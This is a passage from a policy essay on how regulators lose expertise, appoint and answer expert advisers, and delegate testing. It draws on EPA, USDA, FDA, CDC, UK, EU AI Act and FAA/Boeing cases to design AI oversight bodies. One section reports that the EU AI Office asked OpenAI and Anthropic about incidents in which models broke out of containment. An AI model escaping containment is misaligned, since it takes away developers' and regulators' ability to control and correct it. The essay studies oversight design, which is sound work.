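Fotouhi argues that toxicity estimates are partly policy. Somebody has to choose how large a safety margin to apply and which group of people to protect, and different laws call for different choices. He therefore thinks the office that applies a law should make those choices. He also wrote that programme staff had little or no say in IRIS assessments and then lost time reconciling the results with their own legal duties. Gwinn (2026) told Congress in *Draft Opening Testimony* that the programme offices now have more scientists than before.

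Moving scientists into programme offices has some merit. Scientists who never talk to the people writing a rule may spend years on a question nobody needs answered, and the House committee cited earlier reports that had criticised the research office's isolation. But in a programme office, the manager who has to finish a rule on time may also supervise the scientist whose finding would delay it, and the EPA could move only the scientists who stayed.

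The EPA's other defence is that it had to cut backlogs. By law it should review a new chemical within 90 days, and its spokesperson complained that hundreds had waited far longer under President Biden. The agency reassigned some researchers to these reviews, but in fiscal 2025 it completed only 135, down from 165 the year before, and the backlog grew by 19, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (Duvall and Carra, 2026) reported that the agency had slightly reduced the backlog by June 2026.

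The EPA also says it has worked through more than 3,000 overdue notices about chemical risks. That is useful, but staff mostly check such notices for relevance and send them to the right office, which takes much less expertise than assessing a chemical.

### What a successor can't learn from the files

The people who left the EPA in 2025 included members of a team that had developed a faster way to evaluate the health risks of PFAS, a family of thousands of long-lasting chemicals found in water, soil and human blood. Betsy Southerland, a former director of science in the EPA's water office, told Inside Climate News that the agency can't replace them with junior staff, because they "literally developed the testing methodology."

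When a testing team leaves, its instructions, data, code and reports remain. A competent newcomer can use these to repeat a test the team has already run. The team is much less likely to have recorded which versions it tried and dropped, which strange results come from a faulty instrument, or how different a new chemical can be before the method stops working. Writing all of that down would take months, and people notice it is missing only when something goes wrong.

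Suppose rats show no harm from a chemical at a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. An assessor divides by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others, which gives a daily limit of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. If the study was too short to reveal slow damage, the assessor divides by 10 once more and gets 0.01.

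Any recruit can do the division, but deciding whether the study was too short is harder. The manufacturer's toxicologist, who may have worked on this one chemical for 20 years, will argue that it was long enough. If the recruit gives way, the limit becomes ten times looser. A veteran might remember a similar chemical that looked harmless until the second year.

Recruits normally learn this kind of judgement by working next to someone who has it. The EPA's buyouts prevented that. Many of the people who officially retired in December had been at home since July with no access to their work email, according to Jennifer Orme-Zavaleta, a former senior official in the research office. The agency paid them for about five months when they could have been training their successors.

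### How the loss affects decisions

Missed deadlines are the most obvious result, but managers can choose which work falls behind. At the EPA, some of the scientists who moved to new-chemical reviews had been working on ways to detect PFAS. A company waiting to sell a new chemical can complain that its review has passed the 90-day limit, but nobody can easily complain about a detection method that doesn't exist yet. A short-staffed agency can therefore keep its applicants fairly happy while its research dwindles.

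Losing experienced staff can also weaken an agency in court. American judges generally assess a rule on the evidence and reasons the agency gave when it made the rule, so the agency can't fill gaps later. Duvall and Carra report that a federal appeals court sent back the EPA's rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, because the agency lacked substantial evidence for leaving some kinds of exposure unregulated. In 2022 the same court threw out the human-health part of an EPA decision on the weedkiller glyphosate, according to Chemical Processing's *Chemical Industry Ties Draw Scrutiny Over EPA Science Reviews* (2026). The glyphosate ruling came well before the recent departures, and the decaBDE ruling has no known link to them. But staff who have been through such cases know which gaps a judge will notice, and an agency without them will probably lose more often.

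An agency that does less of its own research also relies more on data from the companies it regulates. Fotouhi cites the EPA's pesticide programme as a model because it does full assessments from the "robust data sets it receives," which its regulations require companies to provide. Even when such data are good, they cover only what the regulator thought to ask for. In 2012 EPA scientists were instrumental in finding a new generation of PFAS in the Cape Fear River in North Carolina. An agency that only read companies' submissions might not have known to look there.

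The EPA still employs thousands of people and says its laboratory work will continue, so former EPA scientist Tracey Woodruff goes too far in fearing that industry can now dump whatever it wants because no scientists will be left to notice. It is also too early to blame the departures for any particular bad decision.

### A loss with before-and-after figures

An earlier loss of staff at the US Department of Agriculture gives a better idea of how long the damage lasts. In June 2019 the department announced that it was moving most jobs at two research agencies from Washington to the Kansas City area. The agencies were the Economic Research Service, which studies farming and food, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, which awards research grants. Staff had about four months to decide whether to move, and more than half left.

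The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, measured the effects in *Agency Relocations* (2022). The figure for the fall in reports and articles comes from Government Executive (2023).

| | Before the move | Low point | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff, Economic Research Service | 273 (September 2018) | About 150 (July 2020) | 285 (June 2022) |
| Permanent staff, National Institute of Food and Agriculture | 288 (September 2018) | About 150 (July 2020) | 323 (June 2022) |
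| Research reports and journal articles | Fiscal 2018 level | Down by half (fiscal 2020) | Research reports back near earlier levels (fiscal 2021) |
| Median time to process and fund a competitive grant | 205 days | 235 days | Faster than in any of the previous five years |

Both agencies had therefore largely recovered within about two years, better than many critics expected. The last row suggests that new staff can improve on their predecessors' work, though officials told GAO that many things affect the speed of grants.

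But the headcounts overstate the recovery. Before the move, more than 80% of the staff at each agency had worked there for over two years. By September 2021, only 34% of the staff at the Economic Research Service and 21% at the grants agency had. GAO counted reports and timed grants, but it did not judge whether the new economists' reports were as good as the old ones. The spread of remote work during the pandemic also helped the agencies by letting them hire people who didn't want to live in Kansas City.

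Losses in a few key posts did disproportionate damage. The grants agency lost seven of its eight budget staff in a year. By the end of March 2020 it had paid none of that year's capacity grants, which support research at universities. In earlier years it had paid at least a third of the year's grants by then. Both agencies also lost so many managers that they struggled to make decisions about hiring replacements.

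The Economic Research Service kept up its regular outlook reports because the law required them and managers prioritized them. Its other research suffered, much as PFAS research did at the EPA.

The department predicted in its own briefing papers that 65% to 75% of the Economic Research Service's staff would leave. But in the analysis it used to justify the move, it assumed that nobody would leave and projected savings of $300 million over 15 years. According to the Congressional Research Service, an association of agricultural economists included the value of the lost research and concluded that the move would instead cost between $83 million and $182 million.

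### What carries over to AI bodies

AI evaluators don't have 30 years of experience with frontier models, and a test that was hard for last year's models may be too easy for this year's. One could conclude that an AI body has less to lose when staff leave, because much of what they know will soon be out of date.

Old test results and written instructions both lose their value quickly, so an AI regulator depends even more on people who can design the next test. An EPA scientist could retire and leave a method that worked for another decade. If an AI evaluator leaves behind practice networks that every new model can break into, a successor has to build harder ones and needs to know why the old ones were built that way.

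A slow recovery would also do more harm at an AI regulator. At the pace of mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone would release about 30 important models in the two years that the agriculture agencies needed to recover, and the regulator would have to evaluate many of them with inexperienced staff.

The biggest difference between the EPA and an AI safety unit is size. The EPA could lose 24% of its staff and still cover most subjects. If a unit of 36 lost the same share, the nine people who left might include everyone who understood virus cultures.

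Suppose a body covers six fields, each specialist has a one in four chance of leaving in a given year, and replacements take more than a year to become useful. With one specialist in each field, the chance of losing all expertise in at least one field within the year is 82%. With two it is 32%, and with three it is 9%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that people decide independently, when colleagues often leave together after a reorganisation or follow a friend to a new employer. Rapid leadership changes, such as CAISI's loss of two directors in 2026, might also prompt several people to leave at once.

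### Protections

A legislature can set a minimum number of staff. The EPA's experience suggests that the law has to give a specific figure, because an agency can always say that it has enough people to fulfil its mission. The minimum should also cover skills and experience, since the agriculture agencies refilled their posts mostly with newcomers. A law could require, for example, 40 evaluators, at least half with two years' experience testing models, and forbid the department to spend money on reorganising the body while it is below that level. The legislature also has to fund these posts, which would cost $14 million a year at the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 per person, more than CAISI's whole annual appropriation.

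Overlapping posts protect against the loss of a single person. In the six-field example, adding a third specialist in each field would take six more people and cost about $2.1 million a year, which is a lot for CAISI but only about 2% of AISI's budget. Having a successor start a few months before someone leaves would cost less. But evaluators leaving to join a developer may have to give up access to sensitive material straight away, so the body can't always count on a handover and should have people work in pairs from the start.

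Good documentation makes the remaining staff less dependent on any one colleague. Evaluators should record how to run a test, why they chose it, and what they tried first. To check the notes, a regulator can have someone who did not build the test run it from the notes alone once a year, and see where they get stuck.

Open-source software also helps, because people outside the government can keep using and improving it. Researchers at the EPA's now-closed office built an open-source model of how ozone travels through the atmosphere, and others can still run it. AI bodies have to be more careful, since a developer could train a model on published test questions. They can publish the software that runs the tests but keep the questions private and store a copy of them at another public body.

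Remedies for staff losses help little if nobody notices the losses in time. Official data showed that the EPA had lost just over 13% of its staff by the end of 2025. The next month's release showed a 24% loss, although many of the additional people counted as leaving had stopped work in July. Other figures would have given an earlier warning.

| Figure to track | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| People actually at work, leaving out those on leave before they depart | Losses that the official headcount will show only months later |
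| Team leaders who have left in the past year | Whether anyone is left to train recruits and decide whom to hire |
| Fields with only one specialist | Where a single resignation would end the body's expertise |
| Share of staff with less than two years' experience | Whether a recovery in headcount is also a recovery in skill |
| Research that managers have postponed because no law requires it | Damage that the body's punctual reports would hide |

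A body should send these figures to the legislature every quarter, because its own department may be cutting the staff. If a small team's figures were all published, a rival employer could work out whom to hire. At least the list of fields with a single specialist should therefore go to the responsible committee in confidence.

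## Appointing expert advisers and answering their advice

An oversight body with only one specialist in virus cultures can consult several more by setting up an advisory committee. The members keep their jobs elsewhere and meet a few times a year to answer the body's questions. The EPA's Science Advisory Board usually has 40 to 50 members from many disciplines (Reilly 2025, *‘Do what y’all need to do’*), which is more people than the AI Office has in its whole safety unit.

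Advisers can also say things that staff can't easily say, because they don't depend on the body's managers for a salary or promotion. If they publish their advice, officials who want to reject it have to do so in public. Advisers can catch mistakes in the staff's reasoning, but they can't replace the staff, because they mostly see what the staff show them and can't run six-week evaluations if they meet only a few times a year.

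Officials can shape expert advice without editing it, by choosing committee members whose views they already know or by defining conflicts of interest so that the rule excludes experts they dislike. They can also leave an awkward question off the agenda, dissolve the committee, or never reply to its advice. The EPA's leaders did several of these things between 2017 and 2026, under presidents of both parties.

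### The EPA's rule on grant holders

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred anyone with a current EPA grant from the agency's 22 advisory committees. The EPA's *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017) presented the rule as a way to protect advisers' objectivity from any interference. The rule exempted state and tribal bodies that received grants, according to Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020).

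Pruitt had an argument for barring scientists with EPA grants from the agency's advisory panels. The Daily Signal's *EPA Chief Scott Pruitt Bars Government-Funded Science Advisers From Panels* reported that, by the agency's count, members of its three main panels had received about $77 million in EPA grants over three years while serving. A scientist whose laboratory depends on EPA money might hesitate to tell the EPA that it is wrong. An AI body that pays academics to develop tests and then asks the same academics to review its testing will have this problem too.

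The case against the rule was stronger. The EPA awards its grants competitively, often for work on newly recognised hazards, so the rule removed many of the people who knew most about the questions the committees would face. The agency also already had a milder remedy, which let grant holders serve if they stayed out of matters that specially affected their own grants, according to Midpage's *Physicians for Social Responsibility* (2020).

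The rule was also one-sided. Scientists could not keep both an EPA grant and a seat, but the rule placed no limits on people paid by the industries the EPA regulates, such as a chemical company's toxicologists. Representative Mikie Sherrill pointed out this lack of limits at a 2019 hearing, according to AIP's *EPA Advisory Panel Changes Split Science Committee*.

### What the auditors found

Under the EPA's handbook, staff choose candidates for an advisory committee by collecting nominations and holding interviews. They then draw up a grid that recommends, with reasons, at least one candidate and one alternate for each point of view the committee needs. The administrator makes the final choice, and later readers can use the grid to check whether it followed the staff's advice.

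GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019) found that in 2018 the EPA skipped the grid of staff evaluations for 20 appointments to its two most prominent committees, the Science Advisory Board and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. The clean air committee's seven members review the national limits on pollutants such as soot and ozone. The agency's leaders instead asked for briefings and then chose from the full list of nominees. The EPA told GAO that this process was more robust and that its staff had recorded their evaluations in briefing documents, but it did not supply the documents.

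GAO also checked 74 financial disclosure forms from advisers. Seventeen had no certification from an ethics official that the adviser complied with the rules. The auditors could not tell whether 42 of the forms had been reviewed on time, because nobody had noted when they arrived. An EPA ethics official blamed a lack of staff. The figures show that the forms were checked carelessly, but GAO did not examine whether any of these advisers actually had a conflict of interest.

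The membership changed quickly.

| Members from universities | January 2017 | March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Science Advisory Board | 36 of 47 (77%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Board of Scientific Counselors, which reviews EPA research | 11 of 17 (65%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |

Over the same number of months after the previous change of president, in 2009, the academic share of both boards had barely changed. The EPA said it had deliberately reduced the academic share of the Science Advisory Board because 77% was too much for one "stakeholder group." Thomas Burke, a former EPA science adviser, told the 2019 hearing that this confused stakeholder input with scientific review. He argued that stakeholders should have a say in a policy's goals, but a scientific review needs the right disciplines.

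Burke's distinction matters for AI because a regulator may want to hear from developers, hospitals and civil liberties groups as well as from specialists in network intrusion. It can put the specialists on a separate committee. If everyone shares one committee, an official can remove a specialist and justify the removal as balancing the membership.

The audit also found that 15 of the 17 committees that made appointments in the period had followed the grid procedure. The two exceptions review the science behind expensive rules, where one would expect an administration to want control. GAO did not assess whether the advice got worse, and the reshaped Science Advisory Board later harshly criticised several of the administration's draft rollbacks. Pruitt's successor, Andrew Wheeler, then took away ordinary members' say in which proposed rules the board would examine, and some members saw this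 as retaliation.

### The courts and the missing explanation

When GAO published its audit in July 2019, judges had dismissed all three lawsuits against the grant rule. But in February 2020, a federal judge in New York ruled in *Opinion and Order* (Cote, 2020) that the rule was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision that an agency has not properly justified. The EPA asked to keep the rule while it looked for a better justification, but in April the judge refused and struck it down, calling the agency's failings serious, according to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*.

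A week later the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the EPA had not justified the rule. The agency had previously concluded that grant holders could give unbiased advice on matters unrelated to their grants, but did not address that conclusion in the new rule. The EPA had also bypassed the Office of Government Ethics, which must approve any ethics rules an agency adds. Judge David Tatel wrote that the EPA had "failed to consider an important aspect of the problem," as quoted in E&E News' *D.C. Circuit hands down ‘resounding win for science’*.

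These judges said that an agency has to explain why it excludes its grant holders, but none said that it may never exclude them. The EPA itself noted that it could still adopt such a policy with a reasoned explanation. The rulings also came late, after the rule had been in force for almost two and a half years, and the New York ruling did not require the agency to reopen any committee.

The plaintiffs did better with this argument than they could have expected to by challenging the committees' make-up. American law requires federal advisory committees to be balanced in their views, but GAO noted in 2019 that courts had either refused to judge balance or deferred heavily to the agency. A designer who wants a rule that judges will enforce should therefore require written reasons for appointments as well as a balanced membership.

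### Replacing whole boards

In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed every member of the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee. He cited the court rulings on the grant rule and Wheeler's 2018 decision to disband a panel of soot experts. Regan later reappointed some of the dismissed members.

Tony Cox, a consultant who had chaired the clean air committee, lost his seat. As chair, he had proposed that the EPA consider only studies showing directly that a cut in pollution improves health, according to Harvard EELP's *GAO Report on EPA's Science Advisory Panels*. His proposal would have excluded whole categories of research. Cox and another former adviser, Stanley Young, sued. They argued that the new committees were unbalanced and that Regan had denied them a fair chance to compete for seats, according to the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2022).

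The second Trump administration did the same eight days after taking office. On January 28, 2025, political appointees at the EPA dismissed both committees in a three-paragraph email. Some members were only months into three-year appointments. About an hour before the emails went out, Travis Voyles, one of the appointees, wrote to colleagues, "Do what y'all need to do." Reilly obtained roughly 100 pages of the appointees' correspondence and found no discussion of the reasons for the dismissals, although officials had blacked out what appear to be drafts of the dismissal email. The career official who ran the committees' staff office learned of the decision late that day. The EPA later said it was reversing the politicization of the boards under Biden.

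The agency then went without either committee for more than a year. The EPA's *Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* (2026) lists Cox as chair of the new clean air committee and Young as a member. The other five members come from two state environmental agencies, a steel company, a maker of industrial carbon and a Colorado eye practice. The EPA lists no university affiliation for any of the seven.

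Of the 37 new members of the EPA's Science Advisory Board, 21 come from universities and five from industry, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026). The academic share, 57%, is higher than it was in 2018.

The law may explain why the clean air committee changed more. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA has to explain any important difference between a proposed air quality standard and the committee's recommendations. Judges give those recommendations a lot of weight. A lawyer at Foley Hoag has even called agreement with the committee both necessary and sufficient for a standard to survive in court. An administration that wants a looser standard can avoid writing a difficult explanation by appointing people who will recommend that standard. A duty to answer advisers therefore gives administrations more reason to control who the advisers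 are, so it needs to come with protection against dismissal.

Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026) suggests that if the EPA's advisory committees are purged repeatedly, judges may come to doubt their objectivity and stop deferring to them. The purges could then defeat their own purpose, because neither party could rely on the committees' advice to help defend its decisions in court.

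### When an agency rejects its advisers' view

Officials are entitled to disagree with advisers, who may be wrong or may not have considered everything that matters. Officials or managers override their own experts or advisers when they decide against their recommendation. An override is reasoned if the decision-makers address the advisers' actual argument and give grounds that others can check, and arbitrary if they give no grounds or answer a question the advisers were not asked.

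A famous borderline case is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) June 2021 decision on whether to approve aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials of the drug because an early analysis predicted that both would fail. Later data showed that patients on the high dose had declined slightly more slowly in one trial but had not benefited in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked 11 advisers whether the more favorable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, and the other was uncertain.

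The FDA approved aducanumab anyway, by a route that allows it to rely on an indirect sign of benefit. It relied on evidence that the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. At the November meeting, an FDA official had told the advisers that the agency was not using amyloid in that way, so they never voted on the argument that decided the approval. Three advisers resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history."

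The FDA did publish its reasons, and it required Biogen to run another trial. Its theory also gained some support when lecanemab, a later drug that clears amyloid, modestly slowed decline in a large trial. The agency could still have called the committee back and asked about amyloid. That would have taken a few months, which matters to people with a fatal disease. But few doctors trusted an approval made without that step. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, mostly limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

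The FDA's approval of aducanumab against its advisers' recommendation was unusual. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross, 2019) examined all 376 FDA committee meetings with a vote between 2008 and 2015. The agency departed from the advice in 22% of cases. In three quarters of those it was stricter than its advisers, for example by refusing a drug they had favoured. It was more lenient in roughly 21 meetings, about 5% or 6% of the total. Departures were also more common when the committee had been divided, whereas the aducanumab committee was nearly unanimous.

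The study doesn't show who was right, but its pattern fits the worry, raised earlier, that expert officials can be too cautious. It also suggests an easy way to monitor an AI body, which is to track when its director overrules the advisers. Little may be wrong if this happens one time in five, mostly when the advisers are split and mostly towards caution, but a legislature should ask why if the director often clears models that a united committee thought dangerous.

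Suppose an AI regulator's advisers conclude that a new model gives beginners real help with growing a dangerous virus, and the director decides to take no action. The override is reasoned if the director replies that the advisers looked at the model without its safeguards, and that evaluators who spent 400 hours attacking the safeguards could not get the same help. The advisers can then ask for the records of that testing. The override is not reasoned if the director replies only that the developer takes safety very seriously, because the advisers cannot check that claim.

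### Dismissing advisers for their advice

A government can avoid overriding its advisers by replacing them first. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. He wrote that the committee was full of conflicts of interest and had come to approve vaccines almost regardless of the facts.

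The evidence for widespread conflicts was weak. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that August that the share of members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. The accusation of rubber-stamping is harder to test. A committee that nearly always says yes may be careless, or it may be seeing mostly good proposals, because a vaccine normally reaches it after years of trials. Telling the two apart would require looking at how the committee handled doubtful cases.

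Kennedy named eight replacements two days after the dismissals. In December 2025 the new committee voted 8–3 to end the advice, in place since 1991, that all newborns should get a hepatitis B vaccine. By then the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, had left after less than a month in the job. Monarez told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded that she promise in advance to approve the new advisers' recommendations, but Kennedy denied it.

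If Monarez's account is right, it shows the danger of requiring an agency to follow its advisers, which a legislature might want to do after a case like aducanumab. Whoever controlled the appointments would then control the agency as well. Requiring the agency to answer the advice is safer, because an honest director can still reject bad advice and say why.

Britain wrote down such a duty after it too dismissed an adviser. In October 2009 the home secretary, Alan Johnson, sacked David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist who chaired the government's advisory council on drugs. The council had advised against moving cannabis to a stricter legal category, but ministers had moved it anyway. They had given reasons, including the spread of stronger strains, so the override was defensible. Nutt had criticised the decision in a lecture and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal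 drugs. Johnson said that nobody could be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Several other members of the council resigned.

The government's *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*, published in March 2010, allows advisers to speak publicly about their advice even when it conflicts with government policy, as long as they respect confidentiality and make clear in what capacity they are speaking. Advisers should accept that ministers have a democratic mandate to weigh factors other than science. Ministers should publish their reasons when they reject advice, and describe the evidence accurately. A minister inclined to reject advice should normally meet the committee's chair before making a final decision.

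These rules have no legal force, though the code of conduct for ministers refers to them. Ministers have still disagreed with the drugs council. In 2013 it advised against banning khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant, because it found too little evidence of harm. Theresa May, then home secretary, banned it and explained that Britain might otherwise become a hub for smuggling, since most of the EU had already banned it. Whether or not May was right, her reply gave the council and the public a specific reason to debate. The rules set no deadline for such replies, which would be a bigger problem in AI, where a model may be obsolete within months.

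### The AI Act's Scientific Panel

The EU's AI Act created a panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. Its legal start date was August 2, 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge, but the Commission was still taking applications then and did not appoint the members until June 1, 2026. They took up their posts two months before the Office's enforcement powers began.

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the panel. As written, they protect advisers better than the American rules do, but they leave gaps.

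| | What the rules provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing members | The Commission selects up to 60 people after a public call, with quotas by nationality | The Commission need not publish its reasons for choosing one applicant over another |
| Conflicts of interest | No job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence, and a public declaration of interests | No express ban on shares, recent employment with a provider, or contracts held by a member's employer |
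| Setting the questions | The AI Office requests most work, but members may start an alert on their own | The Commission pays only for work the Office has requested |
| Removing members | The Commission may dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality | All 60 terms last two years and end together, so the Commission could replace everyone in 2028 without dismissing anybody |

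Each EU country was to get at least one member on the scientific panel if a qualified candidate applied, and none could have more than three. At least four fifths of the members had to come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Before the selection, Zenner (2025) criticised these quotas in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, doubting that every small country had an expert on advanced AI. Zenner wanted the Commission to choose people with experience of testing models outside the leading companies.

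The panel turned out better than Zenner feared. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists at least one person from each of the 27 EU countries and 11 from outside the area the quota favours, one short of the maximum. The members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the testing organisation Apollo Research. Most members work at universities. The list does not show whether the quotas kept out stronger candidates, since the Commission has not named the people it turned down.

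The Irish Council for Civil Liberties thinks the conflict rules are too weak. Its letter *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argues that AI companies have spent years funding academics, so the Commission should exclude anyone with a conflict instead of trying to manage it. The letter cites a recent pharmaceutical case as evidence that companies can overturn a decision if the experts behind it were not impartial. That is a serious risk for a regulator whose fines will end up in court. But a complete ban on ties would probably exclude many people who have tested frontier models, just as Pruitt's rule excluded many who had studied new pollutants. The Commission would lose less expertise by keeping members out of work on companies that fund them, as the EPA once did with grant holders.

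The rules contain much less about independence from the AI Office. The Office helps run the panel's secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. The November list of members also includes Alessandro Abate, whom the Office had made its lead scientific adviser by August. If Abate still holds both posts, one of the panel's members works for the body the panel advises. The Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone, which helps, but members may still want the Commission to reappoint them.

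### What happens to a qualified alert

The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert," a formal warning to the AI Office. The panel may issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at European level, or that it is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. At least 31 of the 60 members must vote for it.

The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information from the developer, evaluate the model or require changes. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information at any point before it decides. The Office does not have to act, because under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

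The regulation does not require the Office to give reasons when it closes an alert, the panel's most serious warning. This omission is odd, because the same regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses a national authority's request for the panel's help or the panel's own request for documents. EU law generally obliges institutions to give reasons for their legal acts, but closing an alert may well not count as a legal act.

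The panel may also have trouble gathering evidence. To get a developer's documents, the member leading a piece of work needs the support of 20 members, a third of the panel, and the AI Office then has two weeks to consider the request. If the office agrees and the Commission gets the documents, only the lead member and two colleagues may read them. The other 57 members would have to vote on an alert without seeing the main evidence.

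Suppose the Office takes its full two weeks over the request, the developer takes three weeks to answer, and the three readers need a week. The Office would then have two weeks to consider the alert, so eight weeks would pass before it had to decide. At the mid-2026 pace of releases, the next important model might be out by then. The panel can act sooner if it relies on public evidence, because an alert needs only a reasoned suspicion.

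Confidentiality makes the lack of reasons worse, because the three members who had read the documents could not reveal their contents if the Office closed the alert. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they would disclose business secrets or harm the EU's "strategic interests." That exception is broad, and the Commission would apply it itself. It is also unclear from the rules whether an alert counts as an opinion or recommendation.

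### The panel's first months

So far the AI Office seems to have listened to the panel. On October 9, 2026, the panel held a special meeting with Commissioner Henna Virkkunen about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The panel then contributed questions to the Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked both companies to report every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed since.

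Members first met in person at that meeting, on November 23. The Office briefed them on its first enforcement actions and invited them to propose topics. They spent the afternoon deciding the scope of their early work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The Commission mentions no qualified alert in its account of the meeting.

The new panel made a good start by helping to write questions for two leading developers within six weeks. Influencing the Office was easy in this case because it already wanted to ask. It will be harder when most of the panel wants the Office to act against a model and the Commission would prefer to avoid a dispute with Washington.

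### Terms, publication and replies

Fixed terms protect advisers best if they end at different times. If a committee has 12 members with six-year terms, two of which end each year, a new government could not appoint a majority until its fourth year. By contrast, the EPA's political appointees removed two whole committees in a day. The law should also limit dismissal to causes such as an undeclared conflict of interest, and keep members in their seats until successors arrive, so that nobody can silence a committee by leaving it empty. The US Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on removals probably threatens such protection less for advisers than for regulators, because advisers give no orders.

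Appointments need a written record. Staff or scientific academies should draw up a shortlist and give their reasons. A minister can reasonably make the final choice from that list, but should publish an explanation for choosing anyone not on it. The body could also publish how many advisers come from universities, developers and elsewhere, so that a fall in the university share from 77% to 50% would be visible without an audit.

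Advice should be public by default, including votes and any dissent. Advisers on AI will sometimes have to leave out details that would help an attacker or expose a developer's secrets. In those cases, they can write a short public version that states their conclusion and how confident they are, and put the rest in an annex for the legislature's committee. The advisers should write both versions themselves, because officials could soften a warning when summarising it.

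The regulator should answer its advisers in writing by a fixed date. Two weeks seems reasonable for an urgent warning about a model, and two months for advice on testing methods. The regulator should identify each recommendation it rejects and explain whether it disagrees about the evidence or about how much risk to accept. It should also show the advisers any new evidence before relying on it, which the FDA failed to do properly with the amyloid evidence. If the deadline passes without a reply, the advisers should be free to publish their warning and note that the regulator has not answered it.

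Replying to advisers takes staff time, and a developer fighting a fine could quote an adviser's dissent in court. Officials may also respond to these duties by asking fewer questions, so advisers need the right to raise subjects on their own and to be paid the same for that work as for answering officials' questions.

Most of this would take only modest changes for the AI Office. The Commission could amend its regulation, with the member states' approval, to pay for alerts that members start themselves, let more of them read the evidence, and stagger their terms. The Commission should also have to give the panel written reasons when it closes an alert, as it already does when it refuses a request for documents.

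## Relying on developers' own tests and on auditors they pay

A few dozen evaluators and advisers who meet a few times a year can't check everything a developer reports about a new model. Regulators in this position usually delegate, letting the regulated firm, or someone it pays, carry out checks on their behalf.

### Why regulators delegate

A firm that has spent years on a product has the engineers, test data and equipment to test changes the day it makes them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has about 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*. If the FAA checked every part of a new airliner itself, it would need thousands more specialists, many of whom would have little to do between designs.

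American aviation officials have delegated some checks since the 1920s, and flying has become far safer since then. Delegation can therefore work if the regulator can tell when a delegated check has gone wrong, which the FAA could not do with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### How Boeing came to approve its own flight software

The FAA used to appoint individual Boeing engineers to act on its behalf and deal with them directly. In 2009 it authorised a unit inside Boeing instead. Boeing picked the unit's members, and Boeing managers supervised them. By the time of the 737 MAX, roughly 45 FAA staff were overseeing about 1,500 Boeing employees with this authority.

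The MAX, which Boeing launched in 2011, had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could fly the MAX without simulator training. Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training, so it had a strong reason to make MCAS look minor.

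According to Boeing's minutes from 2013, staff worried that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed.

In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and the FAA's certification engineers were left with an outdated picture of it.

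| | What the FAA's certification engineers had been told | What Boeing knew |
|---|---|---|
| How far MCAS could move the stabiliser at a time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| When it could switch on | In fast, steep manoeuvres | Also in ordinary low-speed flight |
| How soon pilots would react if it misfired | Within about four seconds | A test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten, and judged the result catastrophic |

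The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but the certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. In March 2016 a senior Boeing pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the official who agreed did not know how powerful the system had become.

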